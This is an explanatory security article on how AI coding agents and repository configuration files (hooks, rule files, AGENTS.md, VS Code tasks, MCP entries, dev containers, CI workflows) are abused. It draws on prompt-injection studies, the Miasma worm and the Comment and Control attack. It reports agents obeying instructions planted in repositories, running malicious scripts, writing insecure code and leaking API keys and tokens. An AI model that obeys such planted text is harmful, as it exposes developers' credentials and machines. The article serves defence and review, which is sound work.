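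Blocking the terminal didn't solve the problem. In another 314 tests, the researchers changed the rule so the agent would write the command into the project's main program file, and 277 of the resulting files (88.2%) contained the malicious pattern. When a developer later starts the program, the command runs too, without an approval prompt from the agent.

These figures describe tools from mid-2025. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with later versions, including Sonnet 4.6, and Google has followed Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Gemini 3 generation. Newer models may refuse more often, but the rates above don't measure how much more often. The researchers disguised the attacks only with neutral wording, so a more careful attacker might have done better.

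### How the layout of a repository changes the result

Day and colleagues tested whether where an attacker puts an instruction affects how likely a coding agent is to follow it. They collected 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages and used OpenCode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In each session, they asked the agent to explain the codebase. One file contained an instruction to run a planted script, which printed two harmless markers so the researchers could confirm it had run.

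They split the success rate into two factors. Reachability, R, is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the poisoned file. Compliance, C, is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script. In the repositories with the simplest structure, R was 92.1% and C was 47.6%, so the success rate, R × C, was about 44%.

When the harness loads an AGENTS.md file automatically, R is always 100% because the agent doesn't have to find the file. If an attacker can edit it, the attack's success depends only on whether the model complies. Day and colleagues call AGENTS.md the most successful of the places they tested, but they don't give a separate success rate for it.

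Instructions planted in source files succeeded 38% of the time when the file was two folders below the top of the repository, 24% at three folders and 8.5% at four, mostly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. These figures come from a subset of ten repositories.

Instructions at the top of a README succeeded less often in repositories divided into many connected parts. Across 1,261 sessions, the success rate fell from 44.0% in the simplest group to 26.5% in the most complex. Day and colleagues suggest that teams could lower their risk by making code more modular, but the evidence for that is weak because they compared existing repositories instead of restructuring the same ones. The rate also varied by language, from 22% for Java to 50% for Ruby, and any of these differences could come from other features of the projects.

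The absolute rates also varied widely between tests. In the comparison of simple and complex repositories, the model obeyed an instruction at the top of a README in 31% to 48% of the sessions in which it opened the file. In the test of different positions within the file, the rate for the top position was 8% or less. The second test used only ten repositories, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within one test are more reliable than any single percentage, and the study covers only one model in one harness.

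An AGENTS.md file that forbade running scripts from the repository cut the success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, but a folder name that announced a prompt injection test made no significant difference.

### How the user's request changes the result

Zhu and colleagues kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's requests. They poisoned 20 real repositories, each in two ways, and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on four kinds of task, with four styles of request and three sets of skills and rules, for 1,920 runs in all. The malicious code was in build or test files, not in instruction files, and tried to send a planted secret to a server the researchers controlled. Codex could act without approval.

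| What the user asked for | Runs in which the secret left the machine |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The poison was in a build file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three tasks. Agents seem to check build files for problems but run test files without checking them. In one pair of runs on axios, a JavaScript library, the agent setting up the project noticed a suspicious install command and warned the user, while the agent running the tests executed a poisoned test file and kept trying to get the tests to pass. In the runs where the agent had read the poisoned file, it warned the user 35.7% of the time during installation but only 11.3% of the time during testing.

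The style of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, indirect requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). In their main results, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the poisoned file, but in their case study the agent given the terse request did less work and never reached it. The case study has better evidence because it counts tool calls, 37 against 52. If its explanation is right, a vague request is no protection, because the agent avoided the attack only by leaving part of the job undone. Requests full of typing errors led to slightly more successful attacks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

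In AIShellJack, changing the request made little difference, but there the poison was in rule files, which enter the context whatever the user asks for. A poisoned test file does harm only if the agent runs it, which depends on the task. A harmless line in an instruction file, such as the `npm test` instruction in OpenAI's sample AGENTS.md, could also lead the agent to run a poisoned test file when the user asked for something else. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this combination.

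Tasks ranked similarly by risk with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests was the riskiest task in all three, and Claude Code resisted the attacks best. Adding security rules increased warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks.

### Instructions that a reviewer cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters that most programs don't display. Some have ordinary uses. For example, a zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, and direction marks help to display Arabic and Hebrew. Tag characters include invisible counterparts of the Latin letters, so a person can write a whole sentence in them on a line that looks empty. The characters are still in the file, and the model may receive and interpret them. Day and colleagues cite the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported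 in 2024 that Claude could read instructions written this way.

In March 2025, Pillar Security described an attack on coding assistants that it called the Rules File Backdoor. The attack hides instructions in a rule file to make the assistant write insecure code. Cursor and GitHub Copilot trusted rule files without validating them, so text that a reviewer couldn't see could still steer the assistant. The attack needs no terminal command, and the insecure code can reach the product's users if the team accepts it.

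GitHub and Cursor reportedly replied at first that users are responsible for reviewing what the assistants produce. In May 2025, GitHub reportedly added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps someone who opens the file on the website, but not a developer who pulls the change and starts an agent. Editors differ in which invisible characters they highlight, and their defaults change. A team can check what its tools show by putting a zero-width character in a scratch file and opening it in the editor, the diff view and the review page.

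Searching for hidden characters by Unicode code point is more reliable than reading the file by eye. Tag characters in an instruction file are almost always suspicious, since their main legitimate use is in a few flag emoji. Zero-width characters need more care to interpret, because they also appear in ordinary emoji and several writing systems.

A simpler way to hide text is to put it in a Markdown comment, which doesn't appear in the formatted view. Liu and colleagues cite research, highlighted by the security organisation OWASP, in which three lines of hidden Markdown in a skill were enough to make an agent send out a developer's SSH keys. Reviewers should therefore read the raw file.

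### What ordinary instruction files contain

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with Cursor, Windsurf, Trae, Qoder or Kiro. The shares and ordinary examples in this table come from that study. The last column draws on the attacks described so far.

| Type of rule | Share | Ordinary example | Out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
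| Code implementation | 26.3% | Use a certain naming style | Add a script from an unfamiliar address to every page |
| Workflow and project management | 26.0% | Run the tests before committing | Run an unexplained script before any other work |
| Architecture and design | 18.6% | The project's languages and frameworks | Change settings outside the project |
| Quality assurance | 17.7% | Use parameterised database queries | Turn off a security check |
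| How the AI should behave | 11.5% | Answer directly, without a preamble | Leave an action out of the summary |

Most normal rules concern the code and the team's habits. Only 79 of the 7,310 rules (1.1%) dealt with the agent's use of tools, so a rule about tools deserves a closer look, even though many such rules will be harmless.

Strong wording does not reliably indicate a malicious instruction. One of the ordinary rules that Cai and colleagues quote begins with "MANDATORY" and tells the agent to run the tests before committing. AIShellJack's attack texts relied on the same word. Searching for hostile phrases would miss these attacks, because Liu and colleagues deliberately removed such phrases. A reviewer has to ask what the command does and whether the project needs it.

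Size is a somewhat better clue. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 `.cursorrules` files from GitHub and found a median size of 3.26 KB, with three quarters of the files under 6 KB. The 13 KB AGENTS.md from the Downloads folder was more than twice that size. But the largest file in the sample was over 300 KB, and invisible text may add very little to the size of a short file.

A file's history can also help. In the same sample, 67.3% of files never changed after their creation and 95.8% had only one contributor, so an edit by a second person is unusual in projects like these. However, 68.5% of the repositories had a single maintainer and many looked like hobby projects, so such edits will be much more common in a company.

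In a survey of 99 developers by Cai and colleagues, 38% said they adapt rules from other projects or templates, and 72% said they generate rules with AI and then refine them. The person who committed a file may therefore be unable to explain every line in it. The AIShellJack researchers had copied rules in mind when they poisoned rule files from a public collection.

Reviewers should give skills the same attention, reading the text and any scripts together. Liu and colleagues report that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 public skills and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

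Deleted lines are also worth reviewing. Cai and colleagues counted only about 21 changes to the 290 security rules in their sample, but 13 were deletions. Some were probably tidying, but a reviewer who reads only the added lines in a diff would not notice the removal of an instruction to handle passwords or database queries safely.

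## Files that run commands on a developer's machine

Hooks, folder-open tasks and MCP server entries are more dangerous than instruction files because they run commands whether or not the model follows instructions. They are also easier to judge, because the command is written in the file.

### Three questions for any file

SafeDep judges a configuration file by what it calls trigger, authority and grammar. The trigger is the event that makes a tool read the file, such as opening a folder. Authority is whatever stands between that event and the command: a trust prompt, a model that has to decide to run it, or nothing. Grammar is whether the file format can contain a command.

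| Entry | Trigger | What stands in between | Can it hold a command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook in `.claude/settings.json` | Session start or another event | Folder trust, given once | Yes |
| Gemini CLI hook in `.gemini/settings.json` | Session start or another event | Folder trust, and a new warning if the command changes | Yes |
| Cursor hook in `.cursor/hooks.json` | Session start, opening a workspace or another event | Workspace trust | Yes |
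| VS Code task in `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the folder | Workspace trust, and a setting that is now off by default | Yes |
| MCP server entry, such as one in `.mcp.json` | Session start | Folder trust or approval of the server | Yes |
| JetBrains run configuration in `.idea/` or `.run/` | Usually a click on Run | The developer's click | Yes |
| Git hook | A commit, merge or other Git action | Someone has to activate the hook first | Yes, a whole script |
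| `scripts` in `package.json` or `composer.json` | Installing packages or running tests | Nothing | Yes |
| Gemfile | Almost any Bundler command | Nothing | Yes, a whole program |
| Cursor rule in `.cursor/rules/` | An agent session | The model's decision | Only as text for the model |

The MCP, JetBrains and Git rows describe how these tools usually behave, and a team should check them against its installed versions.

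The middle question is the hardest because the answer may be in another file, such as the one that approved the helper program in Adversa AI's demonstration.

### Hooks in coding agents

Developers use hooks for routine jobs, such as checking tool versions at the start of a session or formatting a file after the agent edits it. Anthropic describes a Claude Code hook as having three levels: an event, a matcher that narrows it (to shell commands, for example) and a handler, which is often a command. Besides the start of a session, events include the end of each response, the start of a subagent and the loading of an instruction file. A reviewer who looks only for session-start hooks would miss a command that runs every time Claude finishes a reply.

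Once a developer has trusted a folder, Claude Code runs that folder's hooks in every later session without asking again. Since version 2.1.0 it also prints nothing when a session-start hook runs, according to SafeDep. Gemini CLI shows a new warning if a hook's command changes, which Claude Code did not do when SafeDep compared the two tools.

GitHub Copilot has hooks too. GitHub's *What are hooks?* gives their location as `.github/hooks/`, and Copilot's command-line tool also reads personal hooks from `~/.copilot/hooks/`. Reviewers who associate `.github` with CI workflows could easily overlook the hooks there.

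Some hooks are safeguards. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, shows hooks for Claude Code and Cursor that block a destructive delete command before the agent can run it. In both examples the settings file only points to a script in a neighbouring folder, so someone could disable the protection by editing the script alone. Cursor also lets the agent's action go ahead if a hook crashes or times out, unless the hook's entry sets `failClosed`. A deleted hook or an edited hook script therefore needs as much scrutiny as a new hook.

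### Cursor has command hooks

Cursor's *Hooks* describes project hooks in `.cursor/hooks.json` that run shell commands, including at the start of a session, once the user has trusted the workspace. Cursor had documented these hooks by 8 May 2026, almost four weeks before the Miasma commit, so the attackers could have used one instead of a Cursor rule. SafeDep states that they used a rule because Cursor has no shell hook, but the documentation contradicts this, and their reason for choosing a rule is unknown.

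Cursor has since added a `workspaceOpen` event, which occurs when the editor opens a folder, before any agent session. A hook on that event works much like a VS Code folder-open task but is defined in a different file. Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a repository on a remote machine, also run the repository's project hooks, except those for session start and opening a workspace.

Cursor can also run Claude Code's hooks. According to its *Third Party Hooks* page, Cursor loads them by default from files including `.claude/settings.json`. According to the May version of the page, users had to turn this option on. Miasma's Claude Code launcher could therefore have started in Cursor, without the model's involvement, for anyone who had enabled the option.

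Users disagree about how reliably Cursor runs Claude Code hooks. In the forum thread *Duplicate notifications when using Claude hooks alongside Cursor*, a user reports that the hooks ran in Cursor with no Claude session open. *Claude hooks don't work* reports the opposite. The evidence is stronger for Cursor's command-line agent. In *No way to opt out of third-party (Claude Code / Codex) config loading*, a user showed from the July 2026 version that the agent always loads Claude Code and Codex configuration files, and Cursor confirmed in a reply that this could not be turned off. A team that uses only Cursor should still review `.claude/settings.json`.

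### Editor tasks that run when a folder opens

A VS Code task starts when the folder opens if its `runOn` option is set to `folderOpen`. Attackers posing as recruiters began using this option in late 2025.

*Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026), written for Jamf, a company that sells security software for Apple devices, describes changes in a campaign known as Contagious Interview. The campaign had earlier used ClickFix, a trick that persuades victims to run a command themselves. Researchers at OpenSourceMalware then reported that it had added VS Code tasks. In December, Jamf found repositories with disguised code hidden in dictionary files. The code ran when the victim opened the folder in VS Code. In January 2026, Jamf found a task that downloaded a program and ran it in the background with no visible output. The program contacted the attackers'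 server every five seconds and could run any code the server sent back.

In the January version, the task held only a command and a web address, so the repository didn't need to contain the harmful program. The attackers changed the address several times, once after the hosting company had removed the program. A malware scan of the repository's code may find nothing, so a reviewer should treat any folder-open task that downloads something as a finding in itself.

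Xhaflaire attributes the campaign to a group working for North Korea but doesn't say how many repositories or victims were involved. In *Contagious Interview*, Alcaraz and Solanki (2026) describe how attackers approached Alcaraz, a security researcher, in the same month. Naumaan and Rubio still have the most reliable count for this type of attack, but they counted emails in a later wave, not infected machines.

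Xhaflaire notes that VS Code asks whether the user trusts the repository's author before it processes the task. According to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), the editor now also turns off automatic tasks by default, so a folder-open task shouldn't start even after the user trusts the folder, unless the user has enabled them. Older versions don't have this protection. Neither safeguard protected Cursor users in the later wave.

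### Entries that start MCP servers

The configuration entry for a local MCP server names a program and its arguments. The agent normally starts the program when a session begins, so that its tools are ready before the developer asks for anything. The entry can name any program the developer's account is allowed to run, even one that offers no useful tools.

A reviewer should look up the program that the entry runs and, if the agent downloads it as a package at launch, check that the entry specifies an exact version. If the program is a script in the repository, the script needs its own review, just like a script named in a rule. An entry for a remote server contains a web address instead of a command, so it starts nothing locally, but the agent can send data to that address.

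Attackers have started to write these entries themselves. Dataminr examined the source code of the Miasma worm after its release and reports that the worm targets 15 coding agents and MCP server settings in `mcp.json`. Earlier reports on the same family of worms listed fewer than half as many tools.

### JetBrains run configurations and Git hooks

JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, store run configurations as XML files in `.idea/` or `.run/`. A run configuration specifies the program to start when a developer presses Run, its arguments and any steps to run first. SafeDep lists these files among the formats that can contain a command but gives no example of an attack that used them. A changed run configuration usually does nothing until the developer next presses Run, and by then they have probably stopped thinking about the pull that changed it. The editors' startup-tasks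 feature can also launch a chosen configuration when a project opens, so a shared project that uses it deserves a closer look.

Git hooks are harder to deliver because cloning a repository doesn't copy them. A team can instead commit its hooks in an ordinary folder and point Git to it with the `core.hooksPath` setting. Cloning doesn't copy that setting either, so the hooks stay inactive until the developer or an install script sets it. Many JavaScript projects use a package that does this during installation. After that, anyone who can change the folder can change what runs at every colleague's next commit, and Git shows no prompt. Pull requests show changes to these scripts but not to anything in `.git`, including `.git/config`, where some settings can also run commands.

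### The Miasma commit to mantine-datatable

On the night of 3 June 2026, an attacker added the same commit to five of Ionut-Cristian Florescu's GitHub repositories within 49 seconds. The most popular, mantine-datatable, provides a data table for websites and had about 1,225 stars. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) lists the six files that the commit changed.

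| File | Lines changed | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | 15 | A hook that runs `node .github/setup.js` at session start |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | 15 | The same text as in the Claude Code file |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | 8 | A rule for every conversation that tells the agent to run the same command as project set-up |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | 13 | A task named "Setup" that runs the same command when the folder opens |
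| `package.json` | 2 | A `test` script that runs the same command |
| `.github/setup.js` | 1 | One unreadable line, 4.3 MB long |

The last file was the dropper, a program that unpacks and starts the malware, in this case a credential stealer. The other five were launchers, each for a different tool that a developer might use. None of the launchers contained malicious code, so a reviewer who judged each file separately might have accepted them all as ordinary project setup.

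The files look much more suspicious together. The commit was titled `chore: update dependencies [skip ci]` but changed no dependencies. It added settings for four editors and agents at once, all of which ran the same script from `.github`, a directory that normally holds workflow definitions and templates. The size column could mislead a hurried reviewer because the 4.3 MB program counts as a single line. Code review pages also often collapse a file that large.

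Nobody reviewed the diff before it took effect, because the attacker wrote directly to the main branch. The `[skip ci]` tag made GitHub skip the project's automated checks, so no test run drew attention to the change.

The commit named GitHub's automation account, github-actions, as its author. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) explains that the author field is plain text and that anyone with permission to add a commit can fill it in. Florescu treats the missing signature as proof of forgery, but a workflow that commits with ordinary Git commands also produces unsigned commits, and his own local commits were unsigned too. A "Verified" badge wouldn't settle the question either, since he found that the worm's code can also create commits that GitHub signs.

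### What the author field hid

When Florescu regained access to his account after about four days, he found that he had missed half of the attack. In *Miasma worm, Part 2*, Florescu (2026) describes a second malicious commit in every repository, on a side branch and under his own name. These commits had messages such as "Bump version", and the attacker had backdated one of them to November 2023. A search for the fake automation account would have missed them all.

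Backdated commits turned out to be the most common type. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* describes a scan on 11 June that found 808 commits that introduced the dropper. All but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer, and their dates ranged from 2013 to 2026. SafeDep and Florescu therefore advise maintainers to check every branch for the dropper file and ignore the listed commit author. The maintainers of one project, metersphere/helm-chart, cleaned their default branch on 8 June, but three other branches still contained the dropper three days later.

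GitHub's logs showed that the attacker's commits came through GitHub's programming interface, using a token for its command-line tool that Florescu had created in January. He had reinstalled both of his computers in May, but that didn't cancel the token, and two-factor login doesn't apply to tokens. SafeDep adds that revoking one token may not be enough, because other tokens under the same app authorisation keep working. The owner has to revoke the whole authorisation.

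Cleaning the repository doesn't clean a developer's machine either. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes how the worm and related versions search the home directory for AI tools' settings files and add a session-start hook to each. They leave existing hooks in place, so the developer's setup keeps working. The new hook has user scope, so it runs in every project, even after the developer deletes the infected clone.

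### Whether opening the folder was enough

SafeDep first reported that opening the project in VS Code or Claude Code ran the malware "with no further interaction". Its later article on configuration files corrects this. VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all ask whether the developer trusts an unfamiliar folder when they first open it, and the planted commands don't run before the developer answers. Neither article mentions that VS Code's new default should have stopped the malware's VS Code launcher in any up-to-date copy of the editor.

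Contributors who already had the project were at greater risk, because Claude Code would not normally ask again if they had trusted the folder before the attack and then pulled the commit. Running the `test` script triggered no prompt for new or existing contributors. The worm added similar launchers to projects in other languages. In a PHP project, it added a command that Composer, the PHP package manager, runs after every installation, and in a Ruby project, it added a line at the top of the Gemfile.

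### How many repositories Miasma reached

The published figures differ mainly because they count different things.

| What someone counted | Number | Counted or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Florescu's repositories | 5, and 1 more in an organisation he controls | Florescu |
| Repositories with both the Claude Code and Gemini hooks, published 5 June | 123 | SafeDep |
| Repositories on that list still infected on 11 June | 86 | SafeDep |
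| All infected repositories that SafeDep confirmed on 11 June | 123, in 56 accounts | SafeDep |
| Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled | 73 | Florescu, Tenable |

The first list had 123 repositories. By 11 June, maintainers had cleaned 21 of them, and another 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. A new search then found 37 infected repositories that weren't on the list, so the current count was coincidentally 123 again, and the total across both sets was at least 160. SafeDep's later article gives 121 affected repositories without explaining the difference, so the published list is the better source.

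SafeDep's figures are minimums because GitHub's code search covers only default branches and skips files over roughly 384 KB. It can find the small launchers but never the dropper, and it misses repositories where only a side branch is infected. The 11 June scan checked every branch of the repositories already identified and found the dropper on 665 branches.

The Microsoft figure counts the repositories GitHub disabled across four Microsoft organisations, according to Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model*. GitHub may have disabled some as a precaution, so fewer could have contained the dropper.

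The worm also spread through npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Tenable counts 32 affected official Red Hat packages on 1 June, and SafeDep, citing the security company StepSecurity, counts 57 packages in more than 286 versions on 3 June. Those attacks ran code during installation, so they belong in a separate total. None of these figures measures how many developers' machines ran the malware.

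## Dev containers and CI workflows

A dev container is an isolated environment for working on one project, with the right compiler, libraries and editor extensions already installed. A file called `devcontainer.json` defines the environment. Projects usually keep this file in `.devcontainer/`, but it can also be a hidden file, `.devcontainer.json`, at the top of the repository. An editor such as VS Code reads the file, builds the container and connects to it.

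A dev container's safety depends largely on devcontainer.json, which comes from the same repository as the code inside it, yet developers often treat containers as a safe place to open unfamiliar code.

### Commands that run during set-up

The open specification for dev containers defines six commands that a tool runs automatically. Development Containers' *Dev Container metadata reference* lists where and when each one runs.

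| Command | Where it runs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `initializeCommand` | On the host | When the tool creates the container and at later starts |
| `onCreateCommand` | In the container | Once, just after the container first starts |
| `updateContentCommand` | In the container | During creation, when there is new source code |
| `postCreateCommand` | In the container | After the tool assigns the container to a user |
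| `postStartCommand` | In the container | At every successful start |
| `postAttachCommand` | In the container | Each time a tool connects |

`initializeCommand` is the most dangerous of the six because it runs on the host, which is normally the developer's own machine, with the developer's permissions. On first use, it runs before the container exists, and teams use it for jobs such as creating a folder the container will need. It also runs at later starts, so a developer who built the container months ago could pull a changed `initializeCommand` and run it the next time they start the container. With a cloud service, the host is a cloud machine, so the command doesn't run on the developer's own machine.

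The other five commands can still do damage, because they can use anything the container can access. In cloud services, `onCreateCommand` and `updateContentCommand` normally get only repository or organisation secrets, while `postCreateCommand` can also use the user's personal secrets.

Each command's value can be a string, a list, or an object with several named commands that run in parallel. A scanner that expects only a string would miss the other two forms.

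Some commands may not be in `devcontainer.json`. Development Containers also lets an image set many of the same properties in a label called `devcontainer.metadata`, which the tool merges with the file when it creates the container. The label can hold the five in-container commands, mounts and privileged mode, but not `initializeCommand`. Running `docker inspect` on the image shows its labels.

### What weakens the isolation

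A program in a plain container can read the container's own files and the project folder, but not the rest of the developer's disk. The malware in the fake-recruiter campaign looked for browser wallets and saved passwords, and it wouldn't find the developer's in such a container.

A mount makes a folder from the host available inside the container. The `mounts` property can attach any folder that Docker can reach, including the home folder and the folder that holds SSH keys. Mounting Docker's control socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, is about as serious as mounting the whole disk, because a program that controls Docker can start a second container with any folder attached.

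The `privileged` property removes most of the limits that Docker places on a container. Some projects need it to run Docker inside the container. Development Containers notes that the security implications are greatest when Docker runs directly on Linux. On macOS and Windows, Docker normally runs containers inside a virtual machine, which adds another barrier. `capAdd`, `securityOpt` and `runArgs`, which passes options straight to Docker, can grant the same powers, so a search for `privileged` alone can miss them.

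A Feature is a packaged add-on, such as the GitHub command-line tool, that the file lists by name. Its install script runs during the container build. The specification's example gives no version, so a project that copies it installs whatever version is current at the next build. Kapner and colleagues found the same weakness in MCP entries.

A container can gain access to the developer's credentials in two ways. The file can copy any of the host's environment variables, which often hold access keys, with an expression such as `${localEnv:VARIABLE_NAME}`. VS Code's dev container extension normally shares the host's Git login and forwards its SSH agent, a program that uses the developer's keys without revealing them. A malicious program in the container couldn't copy these keys, but it could use them to log in to servers while the connection lasts. Running `ssh-add -l` inside the container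 lists the available keys.

### Does a container make an unknown project safe to open?

A dev container limits what a project's code can do after the container starts. It doesn't protect against `initializeCommand`, which runs on the host. The project's author also chooses the container's mounts, privileges and environment variables, so an attacker can use `devcontainer.json` to mount the developer's files in the container.

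Malicious code can also escape the container through the project folder. By default, the tool mounts the source code into the container, and with a bind mount, the host and container share the same files. A malicious package in the container could therefore add a hook to `.claude/settings.json` or change `initializeCommand` itself. The new command would run on the host when the developer next opened the project there or restarted the container.

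A container that the reviewer defines is much safer. The reviewer can copy the source code into it and leave out host mounts, forwarded credentials and the project's own devcontainer.json. A disposable virtual machine is better still for a project already under suspicion. In either case, the reviewer should first read the project's devcontainer.json in a plain text viewer, because an editor with dev container support may offer to build the container.

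### Workflows, runners and secrets

Dev container files can also take effect without a developer present. According to Development Containers' *Supporting tools and services*, the specification's command-line tool can prebuild containers on a service such as GitHub Actions and run the lifecycle commands. The host is then the CI machine.

A CI workflow is a file that lists jobs for a service to run when something happens in a repository, such as a new commit or pull request. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub normally provides a fresh virtual machine for each job, but an organisation can also use its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. These may be inside the company network and keep files from one job to the next.

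GitHub reads workflows from `.github/workflows/`. Each file defines its triggers, runner type and steps. A step can run shell commands or call an action, a reusable program that often comes from someone else's repository. Jobs that publish packages or deploy websites often need secrets, such as cloud keys, which the workflow passes to them. GitHub also gives every job a temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for working with the repository.

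GitLab's equivalent is `.gitlab-ci.yml`, which can include configuration from other files and projects. GitLab normally runs the pipeline for an outsider's merge request in the outsider's copy of the project, without the original project's secrets. If a member starts the pipeline in the original project instead, GitLab uses the outsider's version of the file with the original project's variables. A member should therefore read the changes before doing so.

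### Which version runs on an outside pull request

An outsider usually proposes a change from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. Each file then has two versions, and the workflow's trigger determines which one GitHub uses. The table is based on GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*.

| Trigger | Workflow file comes from | Code that the job checks out by default | Access on a pull request from a fork |
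|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | The pull request | The pull request | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch | The default branch | Secrets, and a token that can write |

An outsider can rewrite a workflow triggered by `pull_request` but gains little, because GitHub withholds the secrets. Projects use `pull_request_target` to label pull requests or post test results on them. An outsider can start these jobs, which have access to secrets, but can't change what they do.

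The protection fails when a maintainer combines `pull_request_target` with a checkout of the contributor's code. Suppose a maintainer wants to test outside contributions against a private package registry that requires a password. They use `pull_request_target` to get the password, then configure the checkout step to fetch the contributor's code. The next step runs `make test`, which takes its commands from the contributor's Makefile, and those commands have access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a pwn request.

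Fetching the code does no harm by itself, so a reviewer has to find the later step that executes it. GitHub points out that installing packages or loading a configuration file can run the contributor's code, as can an obvious build step. Workflows triggered by `issue_comment` (a new comment) or `workflow_run` (the end of another workflow) can have the same flaw.

Attackers look for these mistakes in bulk. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃* (三木, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Wiz named prt-scan. Between 11 March and 2 April 2026, an attacker used six accounts to send more than 500 malicious pull requests to projects with `pull_request_target` workflows. More than 475 came from one account in 26 hours. Wiz put the success rate below 10% because most targets had restricted their workflows, but that could still mean almost 50 successful attacks.

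### GitHub's changes to the rules

GitHub has tightened these rules several times in the past year. Until December 2025, a `pull_request_target` run could use an old workflow from the branch the pull request targeted. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), these runs now always use the workflow on the default branch, so they can't pick up a vulnerable workflow left on another branch.

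In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the action that most workflows use to fetch code. It refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow, or in a `workflow_run` workflow that a pull request started. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for 16 July. Workflows that name a major version, such as `v4`, get the change automatically, but those pinned to an exact release or commit have to be upgraded. This includes workflows that follow GitHub's (2025) recommendation to pin every action to a full commit hash, so that nobody can change the code a workflow runs by changing what a version name points to.

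The checkout change doesn't cover commands that fetch the contributor's code directly with Git, or workflows triggered by comments. A workflow can also turn the protection off with `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it.

The largest change is due on 2 December 2026, when GitHub plans to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. GitHub postponed the change from 2 November and scheduled two short trial periods (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private and internal repositories keep the old behaviour, as does GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version. The new default doesn't replace an event policy that an organisation has already set. A reviewer has to check the policy in GitHub's settings as well as the workflow file, because the same file may run in one repository and not in another.

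All of these rules concern outsiders. Someone with write access can push a branch with a new workflow, and the job will normally get the repository's secrets. AndreyEx's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, which relays research by the security company Aikido, describes an attacker doing this on a large scale in November 2026. The attacker used stolen logins for 4,837 accounts to test for write access in 61,764 repositories. Where they had access, they edited a workflow, added one in a short-lived branch, or added an npm install hook. Aikido confirmed that secrets were stolen in at least 1,835 cases.

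The attacker then reversed the changes and deleted the runs and their logs, all in under a minute. A weekly scan of the default branch would find nothing, so an organisation needs an alert as soon as someone pushes a workflow change to any branch. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* describes a new GitHub check that stops suspicious runs until an owner approves them.

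### When an agent runs in the workflow

Some projects add a coding agent to their workflows to sort new issues or review pull requests. The workflow starts the agent, gives it a key for the model and a GitHub token, and puts the text of the issue or pull request in its prompt. The agent's answer usually appears as a comment.

In CI, there is no trust prompt and nobody to approve individual commands, so the maintainer has to allow them in advance. A few lines in the workflow file therefore determine what the agent can do, replacing the decisions a developer would make during a session.

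The agent may also load its own configuration from the branch under review. With the `pull_request` trigger, the job checks out the contributor's version of the project, including any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or `.claude/settings.json`. An outsider could add an instruction for the agent to approve the change, or a hook that runs before the agent starts work. On a pull request from a fork, such a hook would have access to no secrets beyond a read-only token. The deploy key theft that Adversa AI described requires a job with access to those keys, such as one running on a branch in the same repository.

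An agent in a CI workflow usually needs a secret key to reach its model. GitHub withholds that key when the safe `pull_request` trigger runs on a pull request from a fork, so a maintainer who wants an agent to review outside contributions has a reason to use `pull_request_target` or a comment trigger instead. The agent then reads text from outsiders while it has access to secrets.

GitHub advises treating a contributor's files in such a workflow only as data and never executing them. That is hard with an agent, which may load the contributor's instruction files and run their hooks if it starts in a folder with the contributor's code. Putting the code in a subfolder helps only in part, because Claude Code would ignore the hooks there but still read a CLAUDE.md when it opened a file in the same folder. A safer design keeps the default branch checked out and gives the agent only the text of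 the changes, although that text can still contain a prompt injection.

### What researchers got agents to leak

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published an attack he called Comment and Control. The attacker writes instructions in a GitHub issue or pull request, and an AI agent that reads them returns the stolen secrets through GitHub, so the attacker needs no server. The table combines Guan's post, which ThreatCluster republished, with Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

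| Agent | Where the instructions were | What it leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token, in a comment | Severity rating of 9.4 out of 10 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and text of an issue | Gemini key, in a public comment | Bounty of $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, in a Git push | Bounty of $500 |

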